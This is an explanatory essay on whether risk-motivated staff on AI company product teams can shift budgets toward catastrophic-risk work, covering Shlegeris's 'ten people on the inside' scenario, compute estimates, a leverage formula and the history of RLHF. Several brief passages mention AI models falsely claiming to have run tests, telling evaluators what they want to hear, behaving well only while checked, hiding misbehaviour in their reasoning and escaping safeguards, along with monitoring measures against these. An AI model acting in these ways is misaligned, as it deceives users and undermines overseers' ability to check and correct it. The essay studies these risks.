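# Can Safety-Minded Staff on Product Teams Redirect AI Company Budgets Toward Catastrophic Risk?

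## What the strategy claims

Some people who believe AI could cause a catastrophe take jobs on product teams at the companies that build it. They hope to direct part of a large commercial budget toward reducing that risk. Whether this works depends largely on how AI companies divide their money, chips and staff.

A researcher might join the post-training team at a company such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Post-training follows a model's first large-scale training and shapes how the model behaves for users. The team has a share of the company's compute, meaning time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models, which is usually the company's scarcest resource. It spends nearly all of that share on making the next release more helpful and less prone to mistakes. The researcher points out to her team lead that the model sometimes tells users it has run a test when it hasn't,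 which customers hate. She also thinks this is an early, harmless form of a behaviour that could become harmful once people give models serious responsibilities. The lead gives her some of the team's compute to test each new version for deception. The company pays for this work, so she doesn't need to raise a grant.

She is a risk-motivated researcher, meaning that she took the job mainly to reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe. She wants more catastrophic-risk work, which targets harms on the scale of mass death or loss of human control over AI rather than everyday product harms such as rude or wrong answers. Real people make comparable moves. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith explained why he was leaving a large grantmaker to help design the character and written specification of Claude, Anthropic's model. That is one person's account of his intentions,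 written before he started, so it can't show whether such a hire changes a budget.

### Who does safety work in a frontier company

Frontier companies, which train the most capable models, divide safety work among several kinds of team. Post-training teams do a good deal of it, because the training that makes a model useful also teaches it to refuse requests for things like a nerve-agent recipe. Safeguards teams build classifiers, monitoring, access limits and other measures to block or detect misuse of released models. Trust and safety teams set and enforce the rules on harmful use and protect users. All of these count as product-safety teams, whose main job is to make released models reliable, lawful and hard to misuse, though post-training teams also do plenty of work that has little to do with safety.

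Dedicated risk teams start with possible catastrophes and work backwards to what would prevent them. OpenAI's job advertisement for its Preparedness team lists three tasks: monitoring and predicting what frontier models can do, keeping safeguards and security measures adequate to extreme threats, and setting targets through the company's Preparedness Framework. Like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, this is a safety framework, a published policy that ties safeguards to measured dangerous capabilities. The advertisement also describes the team's work as essential to OpenAI's ability to keep deploying models, so even a team that exists for extreme risks is justified partly on commercial grounds.

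Companies' organisation charts don't clearly separate product work from work on catastrophic risk. The consultancy Arb Research, in its 2025 review of technical AI safety, listed Alignment, Preparedness and Model Policy among OpenAI's safety teams, alongside a Safety Systems group that covered robustness and interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), among other things. The research overlaps too. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted the leading companies' public safety papers by topic and put 39% of them under "enhancing human feedback", which means finding better ways to train advanced models on human preferences when people struggle to judge the output. This research helps a company sell a good assistant, and it also matters to those worried about catastrophe because people may one day have to supervise systems that outperform them.

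Product safety and catastrophic-risk reduction differ in which failures matter most. Arb Research labels each line of research by the case it is meant for: average, pessimistic or worst. It labels ordinary post-training "average", along with classifiers and other layers of defence around a finished model, and labels work that assumes the model is actively trying to subvert its overseers "worst-case". A product-safety team looking at millions of conversations can reasonably be pleased when the rate of bad answers halves. That improvement is worth much less to a risk-motivated researcher if the remaining failures include a model that behaves well only while someone is checking. Arb Research's account of why ordinary post-training might be enough includes the assumptions that a model will find it hard to deceive at the first attempt, and that tuning it toward what people want will also steer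 it away from what they don't. If those assumptions hold, a lot of product work is already catastrophic-risk work, but otherwise much of it is irrelevant to that risk.

Sometimes the two goals conflict. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitorability is how well people or other models can detect misbehaviour by reading that reasoning and the model's actions. Arb Research notes that this kind of monitoring relies on the written reasoning staying faithful to what the model is doing, and that optimisation pressure in training can obscure it. A post-training team that rewards tidy, reassuring reasoning might improve the product but make misbehaviour harder to detect.

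### What can move, and who decides

Redirection means moving money, compute, staff or engineering time to catastrophic-risk work. Relabelling means giving existing work a new name. If a post-training team has checked factual accuracy for years and now files the same checks under "deception", its safety report gets longer but no resources have moved. Outsiders find relabelling hard to spot, which is a good reason to ask about particular resources rather than "investment in safety".

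Money pays for outside testers, data and contractors. Executives and finance staff normally set the totals, and a department head can shift amounts within the department's total. Senior research leaders divide compute among teams, with the next big training run as the main competing use, and each team lead then decides how to use the team's share. The imagined researcher succeeded at the team level by changing how one team used chips it already had, which is much easier than getting the team more chips.

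Headcount is the number of posts a team may fill. Executives approve the posts, but managers choose the people, so a manager worried about catastrophic risk can affect what a team cares about without asking for more posts. The remaining resource, which is easy to overlook, is engineering time and a place in the release schedule. A deception test does little for users if nobody runs it before launch. Somebody also has to build a new monitor into the product, check that it doesn't slow the product down, and get it a release date. Product managers and release leads usually control those dates.

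Companies publish little about this and their arrangements differ, so this account describes the usual pattern in large technology firms, not any particular company. Staff positions, chips and places in the release schedule are also allocated separately. A team can get five new posts but no chips for them, and a researcher who has chips but no place in the release schedule may write a good paper about a model that the company releases unchanged.

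### The six claims

The case for taking such a job rests on a chain of claims:

1. The product budget is large compared with what catastrophic-risk work would otherwise get.
2. Some of the work that the product needs also reduces catastrophic risk.
3. Staff have discretion over part of the budget, or can persuade the people who do.
4. The shift is additional, meaning that it would not have happened without them.
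5. The shift lasts.
6. Its value exceeds what the person gives up by taking the job, plus any harm the job does.

The argument fails if almost any one of its steps is wrong. For example, a huge budget doesn't help someone who can't influence it, and influencing it achieves nothing new if the company was about to fund the same work anyway.

Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on researchers' discretion: "I very rarely get to have anybody work on anything." He added that researchers will work on what they choose. If that is right, a determined person has a lot of freedom over what they work on. But that doesn't mean they can also choose how many chips to use or hold up a launch, since chips and delays cost the company more than a researcher's attention.

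People who favour working inside AI companies have mixed views on persuasion. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a careers charity that takes AI catastrophe seriously, says that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join, though it can be a bonus. It adds that suggestions for change carry far more weight from a high performer, so an employee should spend almost all of her working time on doing her job well. This advice is awkward for someone on a product team, because her job is mostly to work on the product.

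Additionality is the part of a redirected resource that would not have gone to the same work without a particular person or team. Suppose the post-training team goes from using none of its compute on deception tests to using 5%. If embarrassing customer complaints would have led the lead to allocate 4% by the summer anyway, the researcher's contribution is one percentage point, plus the value of starting earlier. Charitable funders face the same problem. *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual*, an essay about charities that depend on a few large donors, argues that a project's impact depends largely on what its donor would otherwise have done with the money. An AI company is an unusual donor because it has selfish reasons to pay for some safety work, and it may well have paid for the useful part anyway.

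The strategy's effect also depends on who would otherwise have been hired. 80,000 Hours is sceptical of people who excuse harmful work by saying that somebody else would do it, partly because a job offer is some evidence that the candidate is better than the next in line. For the strategy, the next candidate's skill matters less than whether she would have asked for the deception tests. She might have done so at a company where many staff already worry about catastrophe.

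A change made by one employee may not last, because her lead may leave or a reorganisation may give the compute to someone else. Her role may also change. 80,000 Hours reports hearing of companies that suggested other roles to people who had applied to work on catastrophic risk, and it advises employees to notice if their role stops having the effect they wanted.

Taking the job means giving up the work she would have done elsewhere, for example at a nonprofit that tests models or in a government institute. Her ordinary work may also speed up AI. 80,000 Hours thinks that the great majority of roles at frontier companies hasten the arrival of very powerful systems and leave less time to make them safe. It judged that post-training contributes less directly than building larger models, but granted that better products attract investment that pays for the next round of development. That judgement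 dates from August 2024, before companies relied so heavily on post-training to make models reason, so it probably understates the direct effect now.

### Neglectedness, and leverage as an exception to it

A common rule of thumb among people who try to do as much good as possible points away from product teams altogether. The neglectedness heuristic is the idea that extra effort does more good where little effort is already going in, because the first people to arrive take the best opportunities. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives it a place in a product of three terms:

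good done per extra dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources per extra dollar)

The terms stand for scale, solvability and neglectedness, in that order. If a problem already receives R dollars a year, one more dollar increases its funding by a fraction 1/R, so the last term shrinks as R grows. 80,000 Hours thinks progress most likely rises with the logarithm of resources, which gives the same result because the slope of log R is 1/R. It therefore says in *How to choose which world problem to focus on* that if two problems are similar in scale, the one with ten times the resources is roughly ten times harder to make progress on.

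By this measure, post-training looks crowded. Arb Research estimated that most of the leading companies together have more than 500 full-time staff working on it "in some sense". The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, so the estimate is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best, but one more person among hundreds still sounds like a small addition.

Supporters of the strategy argue that a safety-minded employee matters mainly for the resources she can steer, and only secondarily for her own work. 80,000 Hours' *In which career can you make the biggest contribution?* calls this leverage, roughly the value of the resources that a person can put toward her chosen solutions, and gives senior government officials as an example. Others make the same argument about public spending. *Why More EAs Should Work in Government*, addressed to effective altruists (people who try to use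 evidence to do the most good), compares about $220 million a year of private philanthropy for farmed animals with the budgets of public agencies, which run into the billions. It concedes that officials can't redirect all of that money. They may not need to, because spending a budget even a few percentage points better could be worth millions, according to 80,000 Hours' *Which careers help the most people?*. Some supporters of working inside AI companies have tried to estimate the leverage there.

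This may not be an exception to the heuristic. The value of moving money is the amount moved multiplied by the difference between the good each dollar does in its new use and the good it did in the old one. Diminishing returns still apply to the new use, but crowding in the old use helps, because the last dollar there does little good. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* makes the general point with the example of nuclear war. Hundreds of millions of dollars a year go to preventing it, but only a small fraction goes to measures such as finding food sources that don't depend on sunlight. Deception testing inside a well-funded post-training team could similarly be a neglected solution.

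It could also be neglected for a good reason, as a commenter under that essay objects. Whether it is depends on what the budget holder is trying to maximise. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) describes how the grantmaker Open Philanthropy tries to equalise marginal returns in its health and wellbeing grants by moving money between causes until the last dollar does as much good in each. If a company did the same to reduce catastrophic risk, a small budget for deception tests would suggest that more spending on them wasn't worthwhile. But a company that equalises marginal revenue will underfund work that mostly benefits people who aren't its customers. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that neglect is a good sign only where others neglect something for bad reasons. It also warns that indirect effort counts. For example, biomedical research in general has probably done more against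 ageing than the few labs that study ageing itself. Product work may likewise have already made the easy gains in honesty, leaving the harder ones to researchers motivated by risk.

General argument won't settle much more, because how far a company neglects catastrophic risk, and why, depends on the company and the year. Assessing a particular case means finding out which resource moved, who or what moved it, how long the change lasted, and whether it would have happened anyway. The cause may be a risk-motivated employee, a chief executive, a regulator or a frightening incident, but only the first directly supports taking the job. Some of the relevant cases concern dedicated risk teams. They can serve as comparisons, since they show how resources fare when catastrophic risk is a team's official purpose, but they aren't examples of a product team changing course.

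## Ten concerned employees in an indifferent company

In January 2025 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, published the essay *Ten people on the inside*. It imagines ten employees with almost no power who are very concerned about misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Their employer occasionally talks about the dangers of very advanced AI but doesn't take misalignment seriously, perhaps least of all the risk from a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

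Shlegeris mostly pictures the ten employees as a small team of their own and doesn't put them on a product team, so his scenario is only a comparison. It is still a useful starting point, because if ten people can get something done in a company that doesn't care, staff at a more sympathetic one should find it easier, although someone else there might have done the same thing anyway.

### What ten people without authority can do

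Much safety planning assumes a more careful employer than the one in this scenario. Shlegeris describes a standard under which a developer would want less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape during their first year of use, and less than 5% even if the model tried quite hard to get around its safeguards. He doubts that companies will hold themselves to this standard under competitive pressure. A reasonable company in a great hurry would fall short of it. The ten employees work for a worse company, which is in a hurry, bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. Shlegeris finds it pretty plausible that a clear leader in AI would be like this, and thinks it very likely that at least some companies will be if many are deploying powerful AI at once.

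The ten have some freedom, because Shlegeris assumes the company is a "do-ocracy", where people who take on a job largely decide how to do it. But they have little political capital. In his account, all they can do is make it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them. Their measures have to fit a limited compute budget and add almost no work for anyone else. He expects the company to undo any measure that makes a colleague's job harder.

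Suppose the ten want to know whether the AI agents that write code inside the company ever do things their users didn't ask for. They could write a program that reads the agents' logs overnight and sends them anything odd. Nobody else would have to change how they work. Or they could require a second engineer to approve every risky action before the agent takes it, which would stop some bad actions instead of discovering them the next morning. But engineers across the company would then have to wait for each other, and the first team to miss a deadline would ask whether the requirement could be removed, an argument the ten would lose. Shlegeris adds that they can make their own part of a measure as complicated as they like, as long as the complications stay inside their team.

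He concludes that "ten is much better than zero" and that ten really thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from such a company, though he doesn't estimate by how much. He reasons that if powerful AI arrives soon, a handful of staff with a small budget may be all the political will that some companies have, and far more people worried about catastrophe will be outside those companies than inside. Outsiders can develop cheap measures in advance, which is an important reason Redwood does the research it does. The ten matter partly because they can put those measures in place at their company, which outsiders can't do.

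If one careless company is far ahead, Shlegeris suggests that more responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize safety research that the leader could adopt over making their own systems safer. If several companies are level, staff at the careless ones should concentrate on preventing a disaster at their own employer and leave research for the wider world to people at more responsible ones.

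Comparing ten concerned employees with none supports hiring the first ten much more strongly than the next hundred. A commenter on the essay who advises people thinking of leaving AI companies makes this point explicitly. The commenter usually advises against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, depending on the person's skills, but makes an exception for Anthropic, where many people would try to put reasonable measures in place anyway. This argument about additionality favours the companies where the work is least pleasant, and the commenter says unpleasantness is a main reason people leave.

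### How much compute the ten would get

Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten with 3% of the company's compute. Ryan Greenblatt, who developed many of the ideas with him, explains the number in the comments. A company like this might have around 1,000 researchers, so ten of them would get about 1% if compute were divided equally. Greenblatt argues for a higher figure because much of what the ten want would look sensible to colleagues who don't share their fears. His examples are monitoring how staff use models internally, training a model to give forecasts and advice, and using models to do safety research.

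Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, also starts from 1% but lowers it because the ten aren't training the next big model, and the teams that are use far more chips per person than anyone else. He also argues that the ten's work should be less useful to the company than other researchers' work, since otherwise those researchers would already be doing it. He arrives at perhaps 0.3%. He allows that a well-chosen group might get 1%, but he sees no reason to assume that the ten are well chosen. A reply to him concedes that at least some of them would need hustle and political savvy that are unusual among AI safety people.

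Shah's second reason is weaker than his first. Companies that grow quickly often overlook useful things, and a researcher who worries about deception may notice a product problem that her colleagues have missed. The point about chips per person is hard to rebut, but the headcount argument needs a small correction because it compares the ten only with other researchers, and some of a company's chips serve customers.

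Another commenter has a simpler objection to the 3% figure. They doubt that a leading AI company, if it were careless and in a rush, would give 3% of its compute spending to people working on something it doesn't care about. The commenter thinks that amount would probably be more than OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, and OpenAI didn't keep that promise.

Anthropic's October 2026 application to sell shares to the public provides real figures for this calculation. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Three percent of that is nearly $270 million, one percent is about $90 million, and Shah's 0.3% is about $27 million. These figures are only a guide to size, because Anthropic is a poor model for the company in the scenario. It is a public benefit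 corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its public purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI.

Those sums also understate what the ten would be asking for. Anthropic told investors that customers want more compute than it has. It took in $16.3 billion of revenue in the half-year and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, or nearly seven dollars of revenue for each dollar of serving cost. An extra chip wouldn't necessarily earn the average return, but an executive who thinks of spare chips as potential sales will see a request for $270 million worth of them as a request for much more. An indifferent company would probably give the ten less than 1%, and only while nobody senior wanted the chips for something else.

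### Whether useful work can leave everyone else alone

Shah says that the compute figure isn't crucial, since people can do useful safety work with 0.3%. He objects much more strongly to the idea that the ten could avoid inconveniencing their colleagues. He says there are "approximately zero useful things" they could do without making someone's workflow harder. He thinks Shlegeris vastly underestimates how complex production systems and the companies that build them are, and how many constraints they work under. Even finding out what another team is doing means interrupting someone busy. Shah says that in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people, information flows badly unless the company fights to improve it.

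A second commenter agrees, saying that engineers at such a company usually get something barely working and then move on. Anyone who wants to change it has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it. That is a serious problem for the ten, because they are offering a lower chance of catastrophe, which their colleagues don't much worry about.

One reply is that Shah has the wrong systems in mind. The ten would mostly work on internal deployments, the models used by the company's own staff, where fewer laws should restrict them than with a product sold to the public. Another is that Shah relies too heavily on Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most. Shah partly agrees. He can imagine the ten monitoring internal deployments asynchronously, checking what the models did after the fact, as in the overnight log reader. He thinks this would still make some people's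 work harder, but probably not by much, especially if the same checks produced analyses that the company found useful for its own reasons.

A smaller version of the scenario is therefore still plausible, since ten people with little support could probably do at least one useful thing. It doesn't follow that a researcher on a product team could do it. She is responsible for the public model, where a half-second delay matters and many other teams have a say, and she may have no work reason to read an internal coding agent's logs. But unlike the ten, she already has the job of changing the product, so nobody will ask why she is working on it. Another commenter points out that some safety measures make the main product more useful, for example by catching jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. That is ordinary work for her, though it's unclear whether it does much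 to reduce catastrophic risk.

Other commenters think the company might shut the ten out in ways that have little to do with workflow. It might separate its teams so strictly that the ten could no longer examine risky projects and would need a volunteer on each one. Managers might come to see people worried about misalignment as troublemakers and stop hiring them. If AI takes over most of the work, a tiny trusted group might run the most dangerous project without telling the rest of the staff. The ten could also try to change minds by gathering evidence of risk, which is one of the three tasks Shlegeris gives them, along with safety measures and research on making models trustworthy. But one commenter fears that a very irresponsible company would block research on risk or prevent its publication, and might not believe such research done elsewhere. These guesses suggest that the ten's freedom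 depends on the company not having thought much about them, but the company is hypothetical, and the guesses don't show how often real managers behave this way.

### Company budgets and the outside field

Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use, though the filing doesn't give that split. At that rate, the company would spend nearly $12 billion a year on research compute in this broad sense, and the rate has been rising quickly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* puts the total compute bill for the first half of 2025 at $2.33 billion, so it nearly quadrupled in a year.

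The field of AI safety is tiny by comparison. In 2025, roughly 600 people worked full-time on technical research and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. This rough count covers organisations known for AI safety, so it misses many academics and most staff on companies' product-safety teams. Only about 90 of the 600 worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Meta, so a group of ten seems less negligible beside them than beside 1,000 researchers.

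Philanthropic spending on AI safety has no single set of accounts, but the headcount gives some idea. Assuming each of the field's 1,100 people costs $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, the field costs about $275 million a year. Philanthropists pay for only part of that, since companies and governments employ some of these people, although grants also cover computing and events. Anthropic's research compute alone, at its early 2026 rate, costs more than forty times that $275 million.

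Shlegeris's 3% looks extraordinary. If ten people controlled 3% of Anthropic's compute, six months of it would be worth about as much as the entire field is assumed to cost in a year. This is probably the best reason to doubt the figure and to care whether the true one is 0.3% or 0.03%.

### A formula for leverage

The size of a budget is only the first of several numbers that matter. A rough way to estimate what one employee's influence is worth is to multiply six of them:

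leverage = annual budget × share moved × probability that this person caused the move × additionality × usefulness relative to outside spending × years it lasts

The result is in dollars of outside safety spending that would do the same amount of good. The *share moved* excludes relabelled work. The *probability* is the chance that her efforts brought the move about. *Additionality* is a fraction here, and applies only to the cases where they did. Lowering both the probability and additionality because customers were complaining would count the same doubt twice. *Usefulness* compares a dollar spent in the company with a dollar spent by a good outside organisation.

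Suppose that the company has an annual research budget of $10 billion, a little under Anthropic's recent rate, and that 0.1% of it moves to catastrophic-risk work. That is $10 million. Suppose also that there is a one-in-ten chance that the researcher caused the move, that half the money would have arrived anyway, that each dollar does 30% as much good as it would outside, and that the arrangement lasts for one year:

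$10 billion × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 1 = $150,000

Every number after the budget is made up for illustration. The result is still informative, because none of the assumptions is especially harsh and together they reduce $10 billion to less than the assumed cost of one outside researcher. On these figures, the money she moved wouldn't by itself make up for the outside work she gave up.

Doubling any of the six factors doubles the answer, so each factor's importance depends on how uncertain it is. The table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time while keeping the others at their middle values. The ranges are guesses too.

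| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Leverage at low value | Leverage at high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $5 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion | $75,000 | $300,000 |
| Share moved | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | $15,000 | $1.5 million |
| Probability she caused it | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | $15,000 | $750,000 |
| Additionality | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | $30,000 | $270,000 |
| Relative usefulness | 0.03 | 0.3 | 1 | $15,000 | $500,000 |
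| Years it lasts | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | $75,000 | $600,000 |

The share of the budget moved affects the answer most, changing it by a factor of 100 across its range. The size of the budget affects it least, even though it makes the strategy sound exciting. Someone choosing between a large company and an enormous one should therefore care much more about what share of the budget she could shift at each.

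The table overstates the importance of the share, however, because it keeps her chance of causing the move at one in ten even as the share grows. In practice, one employee might well persuade her team lead to spend 0.01% of the budget on a new test, but she is very unlikely to be the reason a chief executive moves 1%. If a request ten times as large is one-tenth as likely to succeed, the expected amount moved is the same however much she asks for. Usefulness then becomes the most important uncertainty.

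The argument about workflow also bears on usefulness. The example uses 0.3 because insiders can do only work that needs few resources and that colleagues will tolerate, and they may not be able to publish it. The true figure could be well below that, or negative if the work makes a dangerous product look safe. It could also be above 1, because an outside group often can't test a model that the company hasn't released, and can't install a monitor on the company's internal systems however much it spends. One commenter says that safety techniques in general count only if companies deploy them in time.

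The formula gives a more encouraging result for Shlegeris's ten employees. In a company as indifferent as the one he describes, nobody else is likely to ask for the money, so the probability that they caused the move and its additionality might both be 0.9. With Shah's 0.3% of a $10 billion budget and usefulness still at 0.3, the ten are worth about $7.3 million a year, or $730,000 each. With Shlegeris's 3%, they are worth ten times as much. But if Shah is right that measures nobody objects to do very little good, and usefulness is 0.03, then at 0.3% of the budget each is worth about $73,000. The disputes over budget share and usefulness matter equally here, since each could change the answer tenfold, but even at 0.3% of the budget the ten look worthwhile if they use the compute well.

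The factors also depend on each other, so multiplying their averages can give the wrong answer. In a company full of worried staff, a researcher might have a 0.4 chance of getting her way, but with additionality of only 0.1, because somebody else would soon have asked. In an indifferent company, the figures might be 0.05 and 0.9. The products are 0.04 and 0.045, so she would do about equally well in either. Averaging each factor across the two companies before multiplying gives 0.11, more than twice the right answer. People describing the strategy can easily make this mistake by combining the persuadable managers of one kind of company with the neglected work of the other.

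How long a change lasts is hard to define when a company is growing this fast. A team with $10 million of chips would have held 0.43% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2025 and 0.11% a year later, even if nobody had cut its budget. If the cost of testing a model rises along with the cost of training it, the team has lost most of what it gained. Outsiders can't track such changes because Anthropic treats compute as a single pool and doesn't disclose how it divides that pool between training, research and customers.

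### When there is no safety budget to increase

The formula assumes that money moved to safety will go to its best available use. Shlegeris examined when that assumption is reasonable in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (June 2026). He often uses a model in which a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, which he calls the safety budget. A concerned person can then try to increase that budget or develop measures that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness.

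The model fits a company whose leaders share the worried person's views but are in a hurry. It also fits some companies whose leaders don't share them, if staff can bargain directly. Suppose valuable employees might quit, and the company will make changes up to a certain cost to keep them. The employees ask for the changes that reduce risk most for that cost, and because they work there, they can check that the company has kept its word. When more employees ask for better safety, the budget for it grows and is spent well.

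Pressure from people other than the ten employees works differently. A company criticized by staff who haven't thought much about the subject will pick the measures that calm them at the lowest cost. A company that has to satisfy an outside risk assessor will work on whatever the assessor can justify to his own audience. A regulator has to choose measures in advance, partly based on what outsiders can verify, while the company lobbies to change them. Any of these could move much more money than ten employees could, but each dollar might do almost no good, because nobody in the process is trying to get the most reduction in catastrophic risk for the money. Shlegeris suspects that these cases are more important than the ones where bargaining works well.

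When a company has just promised a worried public that it will spend more on safety, an employee with a worked-out proposal may still be able to steer that spending. Shlegeris recommends carefully directing the company's motivation towards useful measures before it goes to unrelated problems or safety theatre. He also recommends judging a proposal by its political feasibility, which depends on more than its cost to the company. A measure that is easy to explain, easy to verify and popular with some group of colleagues may succeed where a cheaper one fails.

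He still thinks it reasonably likely that a few people installing cheap measures will be important protection against misalignment. But he says he is "less into this theory of change" than when he wrote about the ten employees, and relatively keener on pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices. He also worries that years of taking the companies' point of view have led him to think too much about what people can do with weak influence and too little about how to cause major changes.

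## Learning from human feedback: safety research that became a product method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it does. Researchers who were worried about advanced AI developed the modern version in 2017, and by 2022 OpenAI was using it on the models it sold. It is the earliest large case of safety-motivated people changing how a company trains its products. Most of them worked on a dedicated safety team, so the case doesn't cleanly test the effect of taking a product job. But their method became central to post-training, so if commercial budgets tend to fund catastrophic-risk work as well, there should be some sign of it here.

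### From backflips to language models

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, receives a score called the reward, and adjusts itself to score higher. Someone has to write the rule that produces the score, which is easy for a video game with points but hard for most other tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot scrambling an egg, where a simple rule would often reward behaviour that people don't want. They connected this problem to the wider worry that AI systems might pursue objectives that don't match human values.

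Their solution was to learn the rule from people. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The system then trains against the reward model's scores, which take little computation to produce. Meanwhile, people keep comparing new clips so that the reward model stays accurate as the system's behaviour changes.

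The reward model works much like chess ratings. It gives each clip a score r, and the gap between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer one clip to the other:

P(person prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A and B have equal scores, the model predicts that a person is equally likely to choose either. If A is one point ahead, the model predicts that a person will choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues used about an hour of human time to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, even though it was unclear how to write a reward rule for one.

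Learning from human feedback took about four and a half years to go from teaching backflips to being used in a product. Paul Christiano recalled in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that he had hoped for a language-model version by mid-2018. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving finished the first one in 2019. Some of the team later began applying the results to OpenAI's products, and that effort became a separate team under Ryan Lowe. So staff time moved from safety research towards the product.

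### InstructGPT

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It had learned to predict the next word of web pages, and it wasn't very good at doing what people asked. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might instead explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting how a random web page would continue.

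Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the fix, a set of tuned models called InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to a range of prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt, giving six to 36 comparisons per prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, they had the model answer about 31,000 customer prompts and trained it on the reward model's scores. They added a penalty to keep it close to the version that imitated the contractors, because a model trained too hard on a learned score tends to produce answers that score well but read badly.

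The contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter tuned model to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where answers should use only information from a supplied text, the tuned models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

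The results on harm were much weaker. The tuned models produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but had no advantage without that instruction, and they were no less biased. When told to be toxic, they produced considerably more toxic outputs than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues had prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, and they thought perhaps the greatest limitation of the models was that they usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. The training did more to make the models useful to customers than to prevent misuse.

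Tuning the full-size model added less than 2% to the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. Pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations a second), while the imitation stage took 4.9 and the reinforcement stage took 60. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) put the human feedback at about 20,000 hours. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks at least, spending more on aligning existing models was a better use of money than training larger ones. A finance department could accept that argument without having any view on catastrophic risk.

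They also looked at the "alignment tax", any performance a developer loses by aligning a model. After tuning, GPT-3 did worse on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some of the original pretraining text into the tuning recovered most of the loss. The size of the tax matters because companies may not adopt a technique that makes their models worse at things people want. The ten employees in Shlegeris's scenario face the same difficulty. RLHF largely avoided this difficulty because it made the model better at customers' own tasks.

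In January 2022, OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default on its paid service for developers. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described this as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product.

### How much of the money went to harder problems

RLHF depends on people recognising a good answer. It works for a story about a frog, but fails when a model writes a large program and nobody can find all the bugs. The work most relevant to catastrophic risk is therefore on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. In August 2022, OpenAI said it didn't expect RLHF to be enough to align artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can), and warned that models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear.

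The company did have projects on this. One model wrote chapter summaries to help people judge its summary of a whole book. Another criticised its own answers, which helped people find 50% more flaws on average in a summarisation task. But in its account, OpenAI doesn't say how it split money, chips or staff between these projects and product tuning, and it admits that it was underinvesting in robustness and interpretability.

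InstructGPT's commercial success also can't have caused the oversight work that Christiano's team did on tasks where people need AI help, because that work began before InstructGPT became the default. The evidence fits a modest research programme continuing alongside a growing product better than it fits a redirection of budgets. In 2023, OpenAI promised a specific share of its compute to this kind of work, through its Superalignment team.

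Product teams paid for contractors, labelling software and the engineering needed to run reinforcement learning on large models. Oversight researchers could use all of these, so a more generous count would include them. But OpenAI wanted them for its products anyway, so they are a by-product of commercial spending and are not evidence that a safety-minded employee steered the budget.

Even a full set of accounts might not settle whether spending on RLHF counts as safety spending. *A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment* (2025) lists as a problem that companies use RLHF both for safety and to satisfy users' varied preferences. When a contractor rates a polite refusal above bomb-making instructions, that comparison makes the model both safer and more presentable, so an accountant could reasonably record its cost under either safety or product development.

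### Christiano's defence

Christiano wrote his essay soon after ChatGPT came out, when he had already left OpenAI. He defends RLHF as a necessary first step, because he thinks it is hard to work productively on difficult alignment problems before anyone has implemented the basic solution. He argues that warning that RLHF will eventually fail subtly persuades few people if nobody has tried it and models are still failing in obvious ways. More ambitious proposals use the same ingredients. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge a question too hard to judge alone, and the systems still have to be trained on that person's verdict. He doesn't defend all work on RLHF, and says that researchers should justify each project by the important failures it addresses.

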